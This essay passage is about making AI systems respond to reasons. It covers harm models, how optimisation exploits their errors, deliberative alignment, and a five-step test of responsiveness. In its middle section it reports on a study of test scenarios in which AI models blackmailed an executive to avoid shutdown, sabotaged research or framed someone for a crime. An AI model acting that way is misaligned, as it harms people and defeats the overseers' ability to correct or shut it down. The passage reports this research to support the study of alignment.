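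### Learning harms that are rare or late

The robot with explicit reasons contains a small harm model, the network that estimates the chance that a given move will push someone off the bridge. Dargasz trained it on 30,000 single steps, with everyone in a new random position each time, so the robot encountered people on the bridge far more often than it would in normal use. This is a good way to learn about a rare harm, and it was acceptable because the people were simulated.

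A platform has to learn from what happens to its subscribers. If a video harms one viewer in a thousand, about ten of 10,000 recorded views will involve harm. A model that always predicted "no harm" would be right 99.9% of the time but miss all ten, so engineers can't judge a harm model by its overall accuracy. They can give the ten cases more weight in training, ask clinicians to describe others, or look for records where harm is more common, such as those of people in treatment. If they overrepresent harmful cases, they have to correct the model's probabilities, or it will predict harm too often.

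Delayed feedback is a separate difficulty. The bridge guard gets immediate feedback on whether a move pushed anyone, but a subscriber might relapse four months and 300 videos after the one that started her decline. Reinforcement learners also usually discount later outcomes. Dargasz used a discount factor of 0.9 for the delivery and rescue networks, so an outcome's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each step into the future. An outcome 50 steps away counts for 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of an immediate one. That does little damage in an episode of 100 moves, but a recommendation system with the same setting would give almost no weight to the relapse.

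The usual remedy is to predict an early sign of the harm, such as a subscriber starting to watch at three in the morning. Engineers then have to keep checking that the sign still correlates with the harm, which means tracking some subscribers long enough to see whether the harm occurs.

Even an accurate harm model can make a system behave worse if engineers use it carelessly. Dargasz's shield blocked a move when the estimated risk of pushing someone was above 0.8. If she had retrained the model on a bridge where collisions push people into the water only half the time, its estimates would presumably have been about 0.5, and the shield would have allowed every collision.

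### When the system exploits the model's mistakes

A system that chooses the option with the best score tends to choose options whose harm its model has underestimated. Suppose a platform has 900 gardening videos, each with a 0.20 chance of a click and a 0.001 chance of harm. It also has 100 dieting videos, which viewers with eating disorders click on more often. Each of these has a 0.30 chance of a click and a 0.05 chance of harm. The harm model is right about every gardening video and 95 of the dieting videos, but it gives the other five a harm probability of 0.001. If the score rewards clicks and penalizes predicted harm, those five videos will rank highest.

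With a weight of 3 on harm, the scores are as follows:

| | Predicted harm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening videos | 0.001 | 0.197 |
| 95 dieting videos | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| 5 misjudged dieting videos | 0.001 | 0.297 |

The harm model is right about 99.5% of the videos, yet the top five recommendations are all harmful. Increasing the weight on the model's output doesn't help, because it lowers the scores of the gardening videos by the same amount as those of the five misjudged ones. If people who make dieting videos notice which descriptions the model misses, they will make more videos with similar descriptions.

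Engineers can reduce the problem by checking the harm model on the videos the system actually recommends rather than on a random sample, because its mistakes are concentrated there. They can also penalise options the model is uncertain about, or require a second model with different training to agree. Even with these measures, both models could miss the same thing.

Failures can also occur without any search for the highest score. When Dargasz moved the person blocking one bridge onto the other one, the guard failed to detect the danger, and the robot pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 episodes. The guard had apparently learned to treat one particular square as dangerous, rather than any occupied square. She notes that training on more varied layouts could have prevented this.

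A harm model that is weighted heavily enough makes a system react to harm, and it handles probabilities and degrees that the explicit theory leaves out. But the system is receptive only to harms the model can predict, and it cannot recognise reasons that aren't about harm, such as a promise to the subscriber, unless somebody adds a term for those too.

### Training on principles and the reasons for them

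Language models already have words for promises, illness and fires, so developers can try to teach them principles in ordinary prose. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in December 2024, a model answers requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt and reasons about the policy before answering. OpenAI keeps the good examples, removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy and reason about it without being shown it. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which another model, given the policy, scores the answers.

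Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model, and much of it explains why. A policy can also contain explanations, but a model could learn to cite the right clause without understanding its purpose. For either method, the important question is whether training on reasons changes what a model does in situations the training never covered.

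*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the kind of scenario in which models had earlier blackmailed an executive to avoid shutdown. The tests mainly used Claude Sonnet 4. Before further training, its misconduct rate was 22%, averaged over temptations to commit blackmail, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. The rate fell only to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour. They then added instructions to similar prompts to make the assistant more likely to discuss its ethics and values, generated new answers, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant resisted the temptation in these examples too, but the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens (pieces of text), lowered it to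 about 1%.

These training examples closely resembled the test. In a more demanding experiment, the model learned from conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The assistant had no tools and no temptations of its own. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as the 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The resulting model also did better than the other models tested on an older, broader assessment of misconduct.

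The advice worked well only after Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the research, presents the findings as support for the hypothesis, from the company's discussion of the constitution, that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone.

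The difference between 15% and 3% is good evidence that something in the answers besides the final choice matters, but it is less certain that the reasons made the difference. Answers that discuss ethics also differ in tone, length and thoroughness, and rewriting an answer may improve its advice as well as its explanation. Researchers could test whether the reasons matter by training one model on the original answers and another on answers with the same decisions but with explanations swapped between cases, so that a refusal to sabotage research cites the privacy of medical records. If the second model did equally well, it would have learned an earnest manner rather than the reasons.

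Some of Kutasov and colleagues' other results suggest that character plays a part. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In the sabotage scenario, Claude misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was partly relying on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs act. But a change of name doesn't affect the reasons against sabotage, so a model responding only to those reasons would have behaved the same under any name.

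Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models and measured misconduct in invented scenarios. The experiments also concern the explanations the model gives to users, since the researchers had switched off its private reasoning in the training examples. Still, of all these approaches, the advice experiment came closest to getting a machine to apply a reason in unfamiliar circumstances. But nobody can inspect the model and read its priorities, as one can with the robot, so any claim that it responds to reasons has to be based on tests.

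### Testing a claim of responsiveness

If the platform's engineers claim that their agent responds to subscribers' health as a reason when it chooses videos, they could test the claim in five steps, whichever of the three approaches they used.

1. **Fix the mechanism.** They freeze the weights, instructions, tools, memory and sampling settings, and test the agent as subscribers will meet it. Any later change means testing again.

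2. **Vary the reasons.** Using minimal pairs, they change the subscriber's health in some cases and only her address or the agent's name in others, with reruns to measure chance. They also make the illness more serious in steps, add reasons on the opposite side, and sometimes put the crucial fact in an attachment that nobody mentions.

3. **Include unfamiliar harms.** An illness that the engineers make up can't have appeared in the training data. A leaflet in the subscriber's file might explain that people with the condition faint when they hear bagpipes. An agent with a general idea of damage to health should stop sending her military parades, even if no rule or example mentions either.

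4. **Compare verdict with conduct.** In one session they ask the agent whether it *should* send a certain video, and in another they give it the task and record what it sends. It should have the same information both times, and in the second session nobody should mention ethics.

5. **Intervene on the represented reason.** In the robot, they would delete a rule. In a system with a harm model, they would set the harm estimate to zero. In a language model, they would remove the internal direction for illness and compare the effect with removing a random one, as in the tests of its stated reasons.

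Dargasz's robots show why the steps should be used together. On the original map, the robot with explicit reasons would do well in step 2 if the engineers changed only whether someone was in the water. Moving a person from one bridge to another leaves the reason not to push him just as strong, yet a robot of the same design then pushed people off hundreds of times. It would fail step 3 outright. Step 5 would be easy to carry out, because deleting the rescue rule would stop the rescues.

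Different results would count against different claims. If changing a person's address altered the agent's choices as often as changing their illness, the agent would not be receptive to health at all. If it handled eating disorders well but kept sending parade videos to the woman who faints, the engineers could still claim that it responds to the illnesses it was trained on, but not to health in general. An agent that regularly answered "no" in one session and sent the video in the other would recognise the reason without acting on it. If removing the illness direction changed no more choices than removing a random one, the engineers would have no evidence that the agent acts on that representation, though a second representation might produce the same choices when the first is removed.

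Even if the agent sent no harmful videos in 300 serious cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 1% (the usual upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of trials). On a platform that handled a million such requests a year, that could mean up to 10,000 failures. This matters a great deal for safety but less for whether the agent responds to reasons, since people who respond to reasons also lapse.

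Before testing, the engineers should write down how much more they expect the system to respond to relevant changes than to irrelevant ones, and how many lapses they will tolerate. Otherwise they could excuse almost any bad result as weakness of will.
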